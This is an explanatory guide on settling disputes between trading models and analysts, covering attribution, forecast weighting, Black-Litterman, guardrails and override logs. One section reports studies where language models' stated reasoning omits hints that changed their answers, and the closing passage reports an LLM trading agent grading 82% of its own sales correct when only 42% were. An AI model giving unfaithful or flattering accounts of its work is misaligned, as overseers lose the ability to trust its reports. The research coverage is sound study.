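Khandani and Lo's explanation was that these strategies earn money by trading with people who need to buy or sell quickly, and lose money when news pushes all stocks in the same direction. An explanation like this gives the reviewer of a dispute something specific to look for. If most stocks are moving together on the same news, a signal that relies on prices bouncing back deserves less weight.

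A firm can also look for warning signs in the model itself, such as live returns that no longer match those in past tests. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes a method, *explanation shift*, that compares how much a model relies on each input now with how much it did in the past. If a model that used to depend on profits now depends mainly on trading volume, its past record may be a poor guide.

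Robeco, the Dutch manager whose credit analysts make a final check of purchases, also has a committee that can overrule its quantitative strategies when a model can't capture market circumstances. Robeco told Asian Private Banker that such overrides were most often the exception. Restraint makes sense, because someone who dislikes a signal can always find something unusual about the market. The reviewer should ask which specific condition has changed and how it affects this signal.

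### Old positions and fresh readers

Whether the analyst is defending an old position is best considered last, because the question concerns a colleague's motives and seldom has a clear answer. The best evidence is in the analyst's earlier notes. Suppose an analyst recommended a retailer because it planned to open 50 shops a year. It has opened only ten, and the analyst now recommends it because the shares are cheap. The new reason may be a good one, but someone else should review a recommendation when the original reason for it no longer holds.

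The reviewer can give the same facts, but not the existing rating, to an analyst who has never covered the company. A language model could do this job more cheaply, but only if the reviewer removes the rating first. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) gave 8,868 analyst reports to a range of models. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst on 87% of the reports when the rating was missing and 95% when it was visible. Other models also moved toward the rating they saw, even when it was fake.

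The models' agreement is also weak evidence that the analyst was right. When they could see the ratings, they correctly predicted how the stocks would perform about 33% of the time, while calling every stock neutral would have been right 40% of the time. Even with the rating removed, a model reading the report sees the analyst's arguments, so company filings are a better basis for a second opinion. Ren and colleagues also cite evidence that language models stick to their first judgements as contrary evidence builds up, so the reviewer should start a new session.

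If the analyst turns out to be attached to the stock, the recommendation should count for less. But the attachment is not evidence that the company is a bad investment, so it supports the model's conclusion only by weakening the case against it.

### Experimenting on a black box

Most of these checks are easier if the reviewer knows what drove the signal. Nobody can read this directly from a black-box model, but a reviewer can learn a good deal by experimenting with its inputs.

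*Attribution* divides a forecast among the inputs. A common method, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory called the *Shapley value*. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the forecast. Consider a model that uses only profit growth and momentum, and gives these forecasts:

| Inputs taken from the company (the rest set to average) | Forecast return |
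|---|---|
| Neither | 6% |
| Profit growth only | 9% |
| Momentum only | 7% |
| Both | 12% |

Profit growth adds 3 points if it comes first (9 − 6) and 5 if it comes second (12 − 7), so its share is the average, 4 points. Momentum adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 2. The two shares add up to 6 points, which is how much higher the forecast is than the one for an average company.

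Suppose that the company's extra profit growth came entirely from selling a factory. The attribution is still correct, because profit growth did raise the forecast. A second company with the same momentum and profit growth would have the same attribution, even if its growth came from selling more goods. The method shows what moved the signal, but someone has to read the accounts to find out whether the reason is sound.

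CFA Institute's *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain a Single Trade* (2026) suggests a way to test whether a firm can go beyond attribution. An investor picks one trade and asks the manager to reconstruct it. A strong answer names the signals behind the trade and explains why they should predict returns. Many managers can name the signals but not explain them. According to the article, this is a reason for further questions but not necessarily disqualifying. Managers who can only point to the model's overall performance are a greater concern, although the model may still be right.

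Attributions can also be unstable when inputs overlap, as a stock's six-month and 12-month returns do. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such inputs can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. In 68% of the 77 public datasets they examined, retraining could reverse the order of some inputs. Averaging the results of at least 25 models made reversals rare but left some inputs tied. A reviewer can avoid much of this instability by treating both returns as one input, momentum. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, also notes in its summary of *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) that there is no true answer to check an attribution against.

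An input that strongly affects a model's positions may not make money for the fund. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, traced the effects of inputs through to trading costs and final returns. Some inputs improved returns before costs but reduced them afterwards because they caused so much trading. Adjusting a neural network's exposure to each input according to that input's past effect on performance after costs raised the portfolio's Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.58 to 0.83 and halved its daily turnover. But only about 10% of the yearly effects on the Sharpe ratio were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%, so an input's measured effect in a single year is weak evidence that it is good or bad.

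Re-running the model with one input changed is often more useful in a dispute. If the company's profits would have grown at the average rate without the factory sale, the reviewer can enter that rate, and the forecast drops from 12% to 7%. If the analyst expects 5%, the factory sale explains five of the seven points of disagreement. The five-point drop is larger than the four points in the attribution because the two inputs reinforce each other. In a larger model, the reviewer must also correct every other input that uses the same profits, such as the profit margin, or the test will describe a company that couldn't exist.

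Comparing the trading model with a simpler one can show whether its signal depends on anything unusual. If a basic score built from value, profitability and momentum also rates the stock a sell, the analyst has specific reasons to respond to. If only the more complex model does, the signal may come from a subtle pattern or an error, and the reviewer should check the data more closely.

A simpler model can also imitate the black box. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models for investment advice for 1,000 invented clients, then fitted simpler models to predict the advice from the clients' details. For most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 used the details more evenly.

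The simpler model can explain the original model only if it imitates it accurately. It explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's advice on shares, which is a good fit on average, but the fit may be poor for some clients. A fund that tries this should check that the simpler model gives the disputed stock roughly the same score as the original does.

### Can a language model explain its own signal?

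A language model can write a reason for every signal, but that reason is another output and may not describe what drove the signal. An explanation is called *faithful* if it does describe this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they must use indirect tests, which can give different results.

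Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young cites earlier rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models mentioned it 54% of the time on average. A portfolio manager who tells a model that a stock looks cheap may therefore influence its rating without the explanation mentioning the remark.

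Young also searched the text for words that acknowledged the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a firm that saves only the answers may lose much of the evidence.

Results on financial data were also poor. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four models whether inputs such as a company's financial ratios would raise a prediction, lower it or make little difference. The models' answers matched the measured effect for 25–57% of inputs, when guessing would score 33%. These were small, older models, and they described the general effects of inputs rather than explaining individual predictions. Newer models may do better, but Young's results varied so widely that a firm has to test the model it uses.

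A firm can test a stated reason by changing the facts it mentions and checking whether the answer changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why a Google model misdescribed a short computer program in 26 of 30 responses. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, and when they replaced them with neutral letters, the error appeared in only one of 30. A full investigation used 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1–2, a trivial amount compared with a disputed position of several million dollars. The researchers also tried three tools that examine a model's internal activity, but none predicted the effect of such changes better than reading the transcript did.

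Repeated runs are necessary because language models can give different answers to the same input. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which leading models repeated their results in 50–96% of runs on identical inputs. If a model rates a stock a sell in 80% of runs, one re-run in five will, on average, give a different answer by chance.

If the model's explanation attributes a sell rating to a lawsuit, the reviewer can run the model 30 times with the lawsuit in the documents and 30 times without it. If the proportion of sell ratings barely changes, the lawsuit probably didn't drive the rating, unless the model had learned about it in training. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) uses a similar test, removing one group of evidence at a time, because an explanation can seem convincing even when the prediction doesn't depend on the evidence it cites.

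*The New Quant* (2025) recommends that trading systems never change risk based on reasons that nobody can verify. Some reasons are easy to check against records. *Agentic Trading* (2026) gives the example of a model's explanation that attributes a poor trade to a wide spread, meaning a large gap between buying and selling prices. An auditor can check that explanation against the prices recorded at the time.

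Even an unfaithful explanation may contain a useful lead. If the explanation for a sell signal cites an unpaid tax bill, the analyst can look for the bill in the company's accounts. If it is there, it counts against the stock whether or not it influenced the signal.

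## Turning a disagreement into a position

Sometimes, after every check, the portfolio manager still has two reasonable forecasts that point in opposite directions. The manager can choose one or take a position that reflects both, because a holding can be any size and the less accurate forecast usually still contains some information.

### Weighting the two forecasts

Suppose the model forecasts that a stock will trail the fund's other holdings by 2% over the next year, while the analyst expects it to beat them by 3%. The manager can put a weight *w* on the model and the rest on the analyst:

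combined forecast = *w* × (−2%) + (1 − *w*) × 3%

The best weight depends on how wrong each side usually is. Let σm and σa be the standard deviations of the model's and the analyst's errors, which are roughly their typical sizes, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. If both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, the combined forecast has an error variance that Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, write as:

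*w*²σm² + (1 − *w*)²σa² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσmσa

Plotted against *w*, this is normally a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

2*w*σm² − 2(1 − *w*)σa² + 2(1 − 2*w*)ρσmσa = 0

Solving for *w* gives:

*w* = (σa² − ρσmσa) / (σm² + σa² − 2ρσmσa)

Bates and Granger published this method in 1969, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review the half-century of research that followed.

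Suppose the model's typical error is 4 points and the analyst's is 6. If the errors are unrelated, the model's weight is 36/52, or 0.69, and the combined forecast is about −0.5%. Its typical error is 3.3 points, so the analyst improves the forecast despite being less accurate than the model.

In practice the errors will probably be related, because the model and the analyst both rely on the same company accounts. With a correlation of 0.3, the model's weight rises to (36 − 7.2)/(52 − 14.4), or 0.77, and the combined forecast falls to about −0.8%. The analyst's weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.67 and then turns negative. At 0.8, the combined forecast would be −3.2%, lower than either original forecast. A negative weight can make sense because an analyst who exaggerates the model's mistakes also reveals their direction, but it requires a very precise estimate of the correlation, so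 a firm would do better not to let the analyst's weight fall below zero.

The formula also assumes unbiased forecasts, but analysts have usually been too optimistic. If this analyst's forecasts have run 2 points too high on average, the manager should first reduce the 3% to 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, the combined forecast is then about −1.3%, and correcting for bias has changed it more than accounting for the correlation did.

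The same figures show how large a disagreement to expect. With errors of 4 and 6 points and a correlation of 0.3, the gap between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a gap of 5 points is ordinary. A gap of 20 points is more likely to come from a mistake, and the manager should look for it before averaging the forecasts.

### When the right answer is no trade

If the fund already owns the stock, selling it and buying something else takes two trades. At 0.5% each, they cost 1%. For a large company whose shares cost little to trade, the two trades might cost 0.2% in total.

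| Assumptions | Combined forecast | Net gain from selling if trades cost 1% | Net gain from selling if trades cost 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | −0.5% | −0.5% | 0.3% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | −0.8% | −0.2% | 0.6% |
| Correlation of 0.3, analyst's bias removed | −1.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

When trading costs 1%, only the last forecast justifies a sale. The model's forecast alone would justify selling and the analyst's alone would justify buying more, but the combined forecasts in the first two rows are too small to justify either trade. The manager should leave the holding unchanged whenever the combined forecast lies between −1% and 1%.

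Two funds at the same firm, using the same model and the same analyst, may be right to treat a stock differently if only one of them owns it, because the other has nothing to sell.

### Why even weights are hard to beat

The example assumes the firm knows how large the errors are, but in practice it has to estimate them. Researchers have repeatedly found that a simple average does at least as well as weights estimated from past errors. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, tested this on forecasts of US economic growth, using 6,648 groups of three professional forecasters. On data not used to estimate the weights, the simple average was more accurate in about half of the groups. Claeskens and colleagues explain that estimating the weights introduces its own error, which can exceed the benefit of better weights.

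The problem is much worse for individual stocks, because most of a stock's return in any year comes from events that nobody could have forecast. Elliott and Liao's model implies that these shocks don't change the best weights, since they affect every forecaster equally. But they make the weights very hard to estimate. If the unpredictable part of a stock's return has a standard deviation of 30 points, the trading model's typical error against actual returns is 30.3 points and the analyst's is 30.6, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.98. The best weight on the trading model is still 77%, but the firm has to work this out from a difference of 0.3 points. By Elliott and Liao's formula for the error that estimating weights adds, the firm would need about 340 independent disagreements before estimated weights would be expected to beat an even split.

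Win rates are also hard to interpret. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model in this example would be closer to the actual return only about 52% of the time. A firm that assumes a 55% win rate shouldn't conclude that the model should get 55% of the weight.

Some statisticians suggest ignoring the correlation, which is hard to estimate, and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its squared error. Here that would give the model a weight of 51%, so the firm might as well use an even split.

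Equal weights have done well in other fields. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* covers five business forecasting problems, and in all five, combining the model's forecast with the manager's beat either one alone. On average, the combination explained nine percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. Wang and colleagues report that a simple average of several methods came third for yearly data in M4, a large forecasting competition. They also warn that averaging helps little when the forecasts rely on the same information, and that adding a poor forecast can make the average worse.

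### Black–Litterman for a whole portfolio

A manager with several hundred stocks can't size each holding in isolation. Programs called optimisers choose all the holdings together by balancing expected return against risk, but small changes in the forecasts can produce absurd portfolios. *The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* (He and Litterman, 1999) describes an investor who expects every country's shares to return 7%, then raises the forecast for Germany by 2.5 percentage points and lowers those for France and Britain by the same amount. A standard optimiser then shorts French shares worth 94.8% of the portfolio's value.

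Black and Litterman (1991), in *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies*, avoid this by starting from the market's own forecasts. Their method has four main inputs:

- **Market returns (Π)** are the expected returns that would make investors content to hold every asset in its current market proportion. They equal δΣ*w*, where *w* now stands for those proportions, Σ for the assets' variances and covariances, and δ for investors' aversion to risk.
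- **Trust in the market (τ)** scales the uncertainty around those returns, and a smaller value means more trust.
- **Views (*P* and *Q*)** are the investor's own forecasts. *P* lists the assets in each view and *Q* gives the expected return. PyPortfolioOpt's *Black-Litterman Allocation*, a guide to a software library, gives "AAPL will return 10%" as an absolute view and "GOOG will outperform FB by 3%" as a relative one.
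- **Uncertainty of the views (Ω)** is the variance of the errors that the investor expects in them.

The method combines these into a new set of expected returns:

μ = [(τΣ)⁻¹ + *P*′Ω⁻¹*P*]⁻¹ [(τΣ)⁻¹Π + *P*′Ω⁻¹*Q*]

For one stock and one view, this is the weighting formula with uncorrelated errors, with the market replacing one of the two forecasters. For many stocks, it also adjusts the forecasts for related companies. An optimiser then turns the expected returns into holdings.

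Chen, Da and Schaumburg (2015), in *Implementing Black-Litterman using an Equivalent Formula and Equity Analyst Target Prices*, show how an investor's confidence in their views affects a portfolio, using four stocks that make up 20%, 20%, 40% and 20% of the market. The investor expects the first stock to beat the second and the third, each by 5 points more than the market returns imply. If the investor is certain, the first stock's share of the portfolio rises from 20% to 35%. With a typical error of 1 point in each view, it rises to 33%, and with an error of 10 points, only to 21%. The fourth stock stays at 20% throughout because the investor has no view on it.

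To use the method in a dispute, a firm can enter the signal and the analyst's forecast as two views on the same stock. In the earlier example, the market's forecast is zero, meaning the stock should do neither better nor worse than its risk warrants. MathWorks, which sells mathematical software, notes that He and Litterman set τ at 0.025. For a stock with a volatility of 30%, the market's forecast then has a typical error of about 4.7 percentage points. Including the market's forecast shrinks the bias-corrected forecast from −1.3% to −0.8%, so a sale that costs 1% is no longer worthwhile.

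If trading costs only 0.2%, a sale does pay. In the simplest case, where the stock's risk is unrelated to the rest of the fund, the best amount to sell is the expected gain after costs divided by the product of δ and the stock's variance. He and Litterman's δ of 2.5 gives 0.6% / (2.5 × 0.09), or 2.7% of the fund. A fund that matches the index with 3% in the stock would keep only 0.3%. A manager twice as averse to risk would sell half as much and keep about 1.7%.

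#### Setting the confidence

The uncertainty of the views is the hardest input to set. Investors using the original method set it by hand from experience, according to *Discovering Bayesian Market Views for Intelligent Asset Allocation* (2018). A later version calculates it from the same variances and covariances as the uncertainty of the market returns. This is convenient, but it makes a single view as uncertain as the market's forecast, so the result is always halfway between them. A manager who accepts this setting gives the two equal weight, perhaps without realising it.

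*Grounding Investor Views* (2026) objects that this approach ties a view's uncertainty to the volatility of returns, generally without justification. An analyst may know a volatile drug company well and a stable water utility hardly at all. The paper proposes using a model's output instead. A view is uncertain if the model spreads its probability evenly across several possible opinions of a stock, and confident if the model puts nearly all of it on one. This method is at least reproducible, but a model can be confident and wrong, so a firm would still need to compare the stated uncertainty with actual errors.

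A firm that enters the signal and the analyst's forecast as independent views will also be overconfident if both rely on the same news. The firm can account for this in the off-diagonal entries of Ω, which hold the covariances between the views' errors, but it then needs to estimate the correlation again.

Relative views reduce the effect of analysts' optimism. If an analyst is 2 points too optimistic about every stock, the bias cancels when the analyst compares two stocks. Chen, Da and Schaumburg found that analysts' target prices for S&P 500 companies implied an average return of 19.7% a year from 1999 to 2010, which is useless as a forecast. They used the targets only to compare companies in the same sector, and the resulting portfolio beat the index. But the bias won't cancel completely, because analysts have been most optimistic about the stocks with the worst anomaly scores.

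### Bounds instead of weights

An analyst may be unable to give a precise forecast but still be confident that some outputs are unreasonable. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study a *guardrail*, in which the analyst sets an upper bound, a lower bound or both. The firm follows the model inside the bounds and uses the nearest bound when the model goes outside them:

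final decision = max(lower bound, min(model's output, upper bound))

Their example is a petrol station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows a rival around the corner charges $4.80, so she sets a cap of $5.00 and charges that. If the software had recommended $4.90, she would have accepted it. In a fund, an analyst might limit a holding to between 1% and 3%. The fund would hold 1% if the model proposed 0.5%, and 2% if it proposed 2%.

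Chen, Hu and Li proved that a guardrail set by an analyst usually adds nothing to a well-specified model with ample data. As data accumulate, the model's errors shrink towards zero but the analyst's bounds do not improve, so when the model crosses a bound, the bound is eventually more likely to be wrong than the model.

Their simplest case is a model that averages past observations. If single observations vary by about 30 points and the model has 100 of them, its typical error is 3 points. A cap is then sure to help if, when it is too low, it typically misses by no more than 2.1 points. With 10,000 observations, that margin falls to 0.2 points, and few analysts could be that precise.

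They found three conditions in which a guardrail can help however much data the model has:

1. **The model lacks relevant knowledge.** In their pricing example, the software ignores a competitor's prices. In a fund, the model might not account for a cash takeover bid, and the analyst can cap the forecast price at the offer unless a higher bid is likely.
2. **The model has the wrong form.** Their software assumes that demand falls in a straight line as prices rise, when it really follows a curve. A stock-picking model might similarly assume that the cheaper a stock is, the better it will do, although some very cheap companies are about to fail.
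3. **The data contain errors.** If a vendor overstated one in ten past returns by 20 points, the model's forecasts will be 2 points too high on average, and more data with the same fault won't correct them.

Even then, the bounds have to be well chosen, because tight bounds block sound decisions along with bad ones and loose bounds almost never take effect. In the paper's example of a model with the wrong form, the manager's bounds are $4 and $6, and the faulty model's price is about $5.05. The best price is $4, but the guardrail doesn't correct the model's price because it falls within the bounds.

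The argument against guardrails is weaker for funds than for petrol stations. It assumes that the model's errors vanish as data accumulate, and markets change too much for that to happen with a stock-picking model. But a weak model doesn't make the analyst's bounds better. A bound based on a fact, such as the price in a cash offer, deserves more trust than one based on a feeling that a stock can't fall much further. Analysts should set their bounds, like their forecasts, before they see the model's signal.

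### Halving the position

A common compromise is to halve the disputed position. If the model proposes selling a 3% holding and the analyst wants to keep it, the fund keeps 1.5%. This is often close to the best choice.

Suppose either the model or the analyst has the right position and the other is wrong by a distance *d*. In standard portfolio theory, the cost of a wrong position grows with the square of the error, so being off by 2% of the fund costs four times as much as being off by 1%. If the model is right with probability *p*, following it has an expected cost proportional to (1 − *p*)*d*². A position midway between the two is off by *d*/2 whichever side is right, so its cost is proportional to 0.25*d*². The midpoint is therefore better than following the model unless the model has more than a 75% chance of being right, and the same holds for the analyst. If the model has a 55% chance,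 following it costs 0.45*d*² and the midpoint costs 0.25*d*². The ideal split, 55% model and 45% analyst, costs 0.2475*d*², so the manager gains almost nothing by fine-tuning the split.

Weighting the two forecasts equally is a bad idea when one is much less accurate. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the model alone only if the analyst's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 1.5. The analyst with a 6-point error is roughly at that limit, and the average has an error of 4.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the model alone.

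Halving a position avoids a decision in only two cases. The first is when the firm could settle the dispute by checking a fact. If a stock looks cheap because the data feed mishandled a share split, buying half as much still means buying on a false figure. The second is when a manager halves the position to keep the peace without asking what the evidence supports, even if the result happens to be reasonable.

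The manager also has to be clear about what to halve. If the analyst wants to raise the 3% holding to 5% and the model proposes zero, the midpoint is 2.5%. Halving the current holding gives 1.5%, which is closer to the model's proposal. Selling half of a holding also makes no sense if the combined forecast doesn't cover the cost of the trade.

If a manager always splits the difference between an analyst and a model, an analyst who wants a 3% holding when the model proposes zero can ask for 6%, and the model's proposal will stay at zero. The firm can prevent this by collecting the analyst's return forecast and calculating the position from it, because an inflated forecast will eventually show up in the analyst's error record.

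### The missing error record

The weighting formula requires each side's typical error, the correlation between the errors and any bias. Many firms have none of these for their analysts. A buy rating isn't a numerical forecast, and a target price is of little use without a date. Even a firm that collects proper forecasts will accumulate them slowly. Chen, Da and Schaumburg note that sell-side analysts typically cover about six stocks. At one forecast per stock per year, an analyst would need 57 years to produce 340 cases, even if every forecast conflicted with the model's.

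Bias is just as hard to measure for one person. With 100 forecasts and 30 points of unpredictable variation in returns, the estimate of an analyst's average error is uncertain by about 3 points, so a measured 2-point bias could easily be due to chance. A team of 20 analysts might produce 340 cases in about three years, but their combined record would give one weight for the whole team and would not show who its best members are. The model's record may be just as short, because a major redesign or a switch to a new language model makes the old results a poor guide.

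A firm can deal with this by starting from an even split and moving towards the estimated weight as cases accumulate:

weight on the model = (340 × 0.5 + *n* × estimated weight) / (340 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of past disagreements, and 340 is the break-even figure from the earlier example. Each firm would have to recalculate that figure for its own stocks. With 100 past disagreements and an estimate of 0.77, the model would get a weight of 0.56.

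## Measuring whether overrides help

Overrides need their own error record, because a manager can forecast well and still pick the wrong moments to overrule the model. Northern Trust credited managers' decisions with a third of a strategy's excess return. A firm can support such a claim only if it has recorded each decision in an override log and can work out what the model would have earned alone. It can do the latter with a *shadow portfolio*, a paper portfolio that follows every signal without overrides.

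### The override log

In the medical-equipment example, the committee kept 2% of the fund in a company that the model wanted to cut to 0.5%. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:40, stamped by the system | Proves that the entry came before the outcome |
| Model's output | Version 4.2, recommended holding 0.5% | Preserves the signal even if the model changes |
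| Analyst's view | Buy, expected to beat the fund's other holdings by 6% | Lets the firm score the analyst separately |
| Decision and size | Hold 2%, an override of 1.5% of the fund | Sets the amount to score |
| People | Who asked for the override and who approved it | Links results to individuals |
| Reason code and evidence | "New fact": hospital contract announced on 24 February | Groups similar overrides |
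| Prediction | 70% chance that the company raises its sales forecast at the next results | Gives an early test of the reasoning |
| Expiry and scoring date | Next results or 60 trading days, whichever comes first | Stops anyone from choosing a flattering end date |
| Dissent | The person responsible for the model expects a cut in the sales forecast | Preserves the losing argument |

The firm should also log requests it refused, because otherwise it can't tell whether its approvers turn down the right ones. Decisions to follow the model against an analyst, such as the Apple sale, need an entry too.

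*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), as it stood in British law at the start of 2024, requires banks that grade borrowers with their own models to document each override and who was responsible for it. They must also analyse how loans with overridden grades performed, including the results for each person responsible.

People can't reliably fill in the log afterwards. Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, found that investors remembered their returns as better than they were and recalled winners more readily than losers. *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* also reports an experiment with 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, in which those more prone to believe they "knew it all along" performed worse. This is only a correlation,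 but a manager who misremembers how uncertain a decision felt will learn the wrong lesson from it. The system should therefore lock each entry when it is saved and add any correction as a new, dated line.

### Comparing the fund with its shadow

The shadow portfolio starts with the fund's real holdings and receives the same client deposits and withdrawals. It must obey the same order limits and pay realistic trading costs. It also has to use the signals that the model produced at the time, since a later version of the model may have learned from the very events in question. The value of the overrides is then:

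value = real portfolio's return after costs − shadow portfolio's return after costs

The same subtraction works for a single override. Suppose the model proposes putting $10 million, or 1% of a $1 billion fund, into a retailer. The manager suspects fraud and blocks the purchase, and the fund spreads the money over its other purchases. By the scoring date, the retailer has fallen 8% and the other purchases have risen 2%. Either way, buying $10 million of shares costs $50,000. After that cost, the real portfolio has made $150,000 on the money and the shadow portfolio has lost $850,000, so the veto was worth $1 million, or 10% of the amount involved. If the retailer had risen 12% instead, the veto would have cost $1 million, but the fund's accounts would still show a small profit and no sign of a mistake.

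A reduced sale is easier to misjudge. Suppose the model proposes selling a $30 million holding and the manager sells only half. The remaining $15 million gains 4%, or $600,000, which the manager may well count as a success. The shadow portfolio sells the other half too and buys stocks that gain 6%, or $900,000. Its two extra trades cost $150,000, leaving $750,000. The override has lost $150,000, or 1% of the amount involved. If the override expires on the scoring date and the fund then makes the same two trades, the real portfolio also pays the $150,000, and the loss doubles to $300,000, or 2%. A firm that ignores this deferred cost will overrate every decision to delay a sale.

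*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of such comparisons. It describes Steward, a trading system built from language models, which ran on live market data for 102 trading days, from April to September 2026, with a $100,000 practice account. Steward had nine AI agents with separate roles, including four analysts that reported to a portfolio manager. The portfolio manager set target holdings, and a risk manager could reject or change them, much as a person might override a model. No human took part in the trading. Because the system saved every decision, the researchers could calculate what the account would have earned without some of the steps.

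| Portfolio | Return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager's targets, with no early exits | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| With the system's exit rules added | 11.6% | 15.0% |
| With the risk manager's changes also added | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| The actual account | 5.0% | 9.0% |

The risk manager's changes raised the return by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be luck over five months. They also cut volatility by about a fifth, a benefit that comparing returns alone would not have shown.

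The largest gap, 7.2 points, is between the last simulation and the actual account, and little of it can be attributed to bad judgement about stocks. The simulation assumed that the account reached its targets at each day's closing price, but 180 of the 492 orders expired or were cancelled before being filled, and the account had on average 56% of its money invested instead of 79%. A firm whose shadow portfolio fills every order at a convenient price will blame its managers for the same kind of gap. Before measuring overrides, the firm should compare the shadow and actual portfolios over a period without any, and correct the shadow portfolio until the two match.

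### Why one result proves little

Whether a single override made money doesn't show whether it was a good decision, because luck also affects the result. Schwarte's sale of Apple shares looked wrong for about twelve weeks before it looked right. Luck averages out over many overrides, but slowly.

Suppose a firm's overrides add 0.5% of the amount involved on average, and individual results vary around that with a standard deviation of 8%. The usual test is the *t-statistic*, the average divided by its standard error:

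t = average / (standard deviation / √*n*)

A t-statistic of 2 is the conventional threshold because luck alone would produce a value at least that far from zero only about one time in 20. Setting t to 2 gives √*n* = 2 × 8 / 0.5 = 32, so the firm needs 32², or 1,024, independent overrides. At 50 a year, that takes about 20 years.

Even this is optimistic, because with 1,024 overrides the expected t-statistic is 2, so the firm would still fall short of the threshold about half the time. The firm would need roughly 2,060 overrides, or 41 years, for an 80% chance of reaching it. With 50 overrides a year, managers with this much skill would still show a loss in about one year out of three.

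### What a firm can learn sooner

Grouping overrides by reason code can help because some are probably much more valuable than others. At the car-parts retailer studied by Kesavan and Kushwaha, overrides reduced profits overall but raised them for products with growing sales. Zalando, the German online fashion retailer, found similarly mixed results. Its software sets prices, and managers who know the fashion market can override them with larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company randomly blocked some of these overrides.

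The first experiment covered 32,000 products and blocked only overrides that the company's own forecasts rated as poor, which raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked overrides of every quality, which reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. The near-zero average effect therefore combined helpful and harmful overrides, which the company could partly tell apart in advance.

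Zalando had to experiment because it couldn't observe how well a dress would have sold at the other price. A fund has an easier task because it can see a stock's return whether or not it bought the stock. Unless its own trading would have moved the price, the fund can measure the effect of overrides without blocking any, by comparing its returns with those of a shadow portfolio that follows the model.

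If overrides based on a new fact add 2% on average rather than 0.5%, the firm needs only 64 of them to expect a t-statistic of 2. But it should choose a few codes in advance, because with ten codes and no skill, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will pass the threshold in either direction by luck.

The firm can also remove noise unrelated to the reason for the override. If a manager keeps a drug company's stock because of a trial result, a rise in all drug shares is irrelevant, so the firm can measure the stock against its industry. If industry moves account for half the variance in results, removing them halves the number of overrides needed, to 512. This adjustment would be wrong for an override that was a bet on the industry itself.

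Predictions in the log give much faster feedback than returns. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance advised banks to supplement tests of long-range forecasts with evaluation over shorter periods, and a prediction about the next quarterly results can be checked this way. One way to score a prediction is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

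Suppose a manager gives 30 separate predictions an 80% chance each, and only 15 come true. If the 80% had been accurate, a result that bad would occur about one time in 4,000. A firm can therefore detect serious overconfidence from 30 predictions, but it would learn almost nothing from 30 returns. The firm still needs to score both, because a correct prediction doesn't guarantee a profit if the share price already reflects it. A manager who predicts events well but loses money on them is probably acting on news that other investors also have.

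Large losses deserve separate attention, especially where people hold a veto mainly to catch frauds and other disasters. Suppose 49 vetoes each cost 0.5% of the amount involved, and the fiftieth avoids a 60% loss. The average veto gains 0.7%, but all of the gain comes from one case, and no statistical test can show whether that case was skill. A reviewer can, however, use the log to check whether the manager vetoed the stock for the reason it later collapsed. A manager who suspected false accounts deserves credit if the accounts turn out to be false, but much less if the stock collapsed because a factory burned down. The firm should also compare the worst months of the real and shadow portfolios, since overrides that add nothing to returns may still be worth having if they limit large losses.

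### How the figures mislead

Steward shows how badly a decision-maker can grade its own work. Every evening, one of its agents reviewed recent trades and marked each as correct, premature or wrong. It marked 134 of 163 sales (82%) as correct. Feng and colleagues then used a program to check the sales, counting each as correct only if the stock did worse than the S&P 500 over the next 20 trading days. By that standard, only 42% of the sales the agents had chosen to make were correct. The agents made $800 on the shares they sold, which later gained another $19,900.

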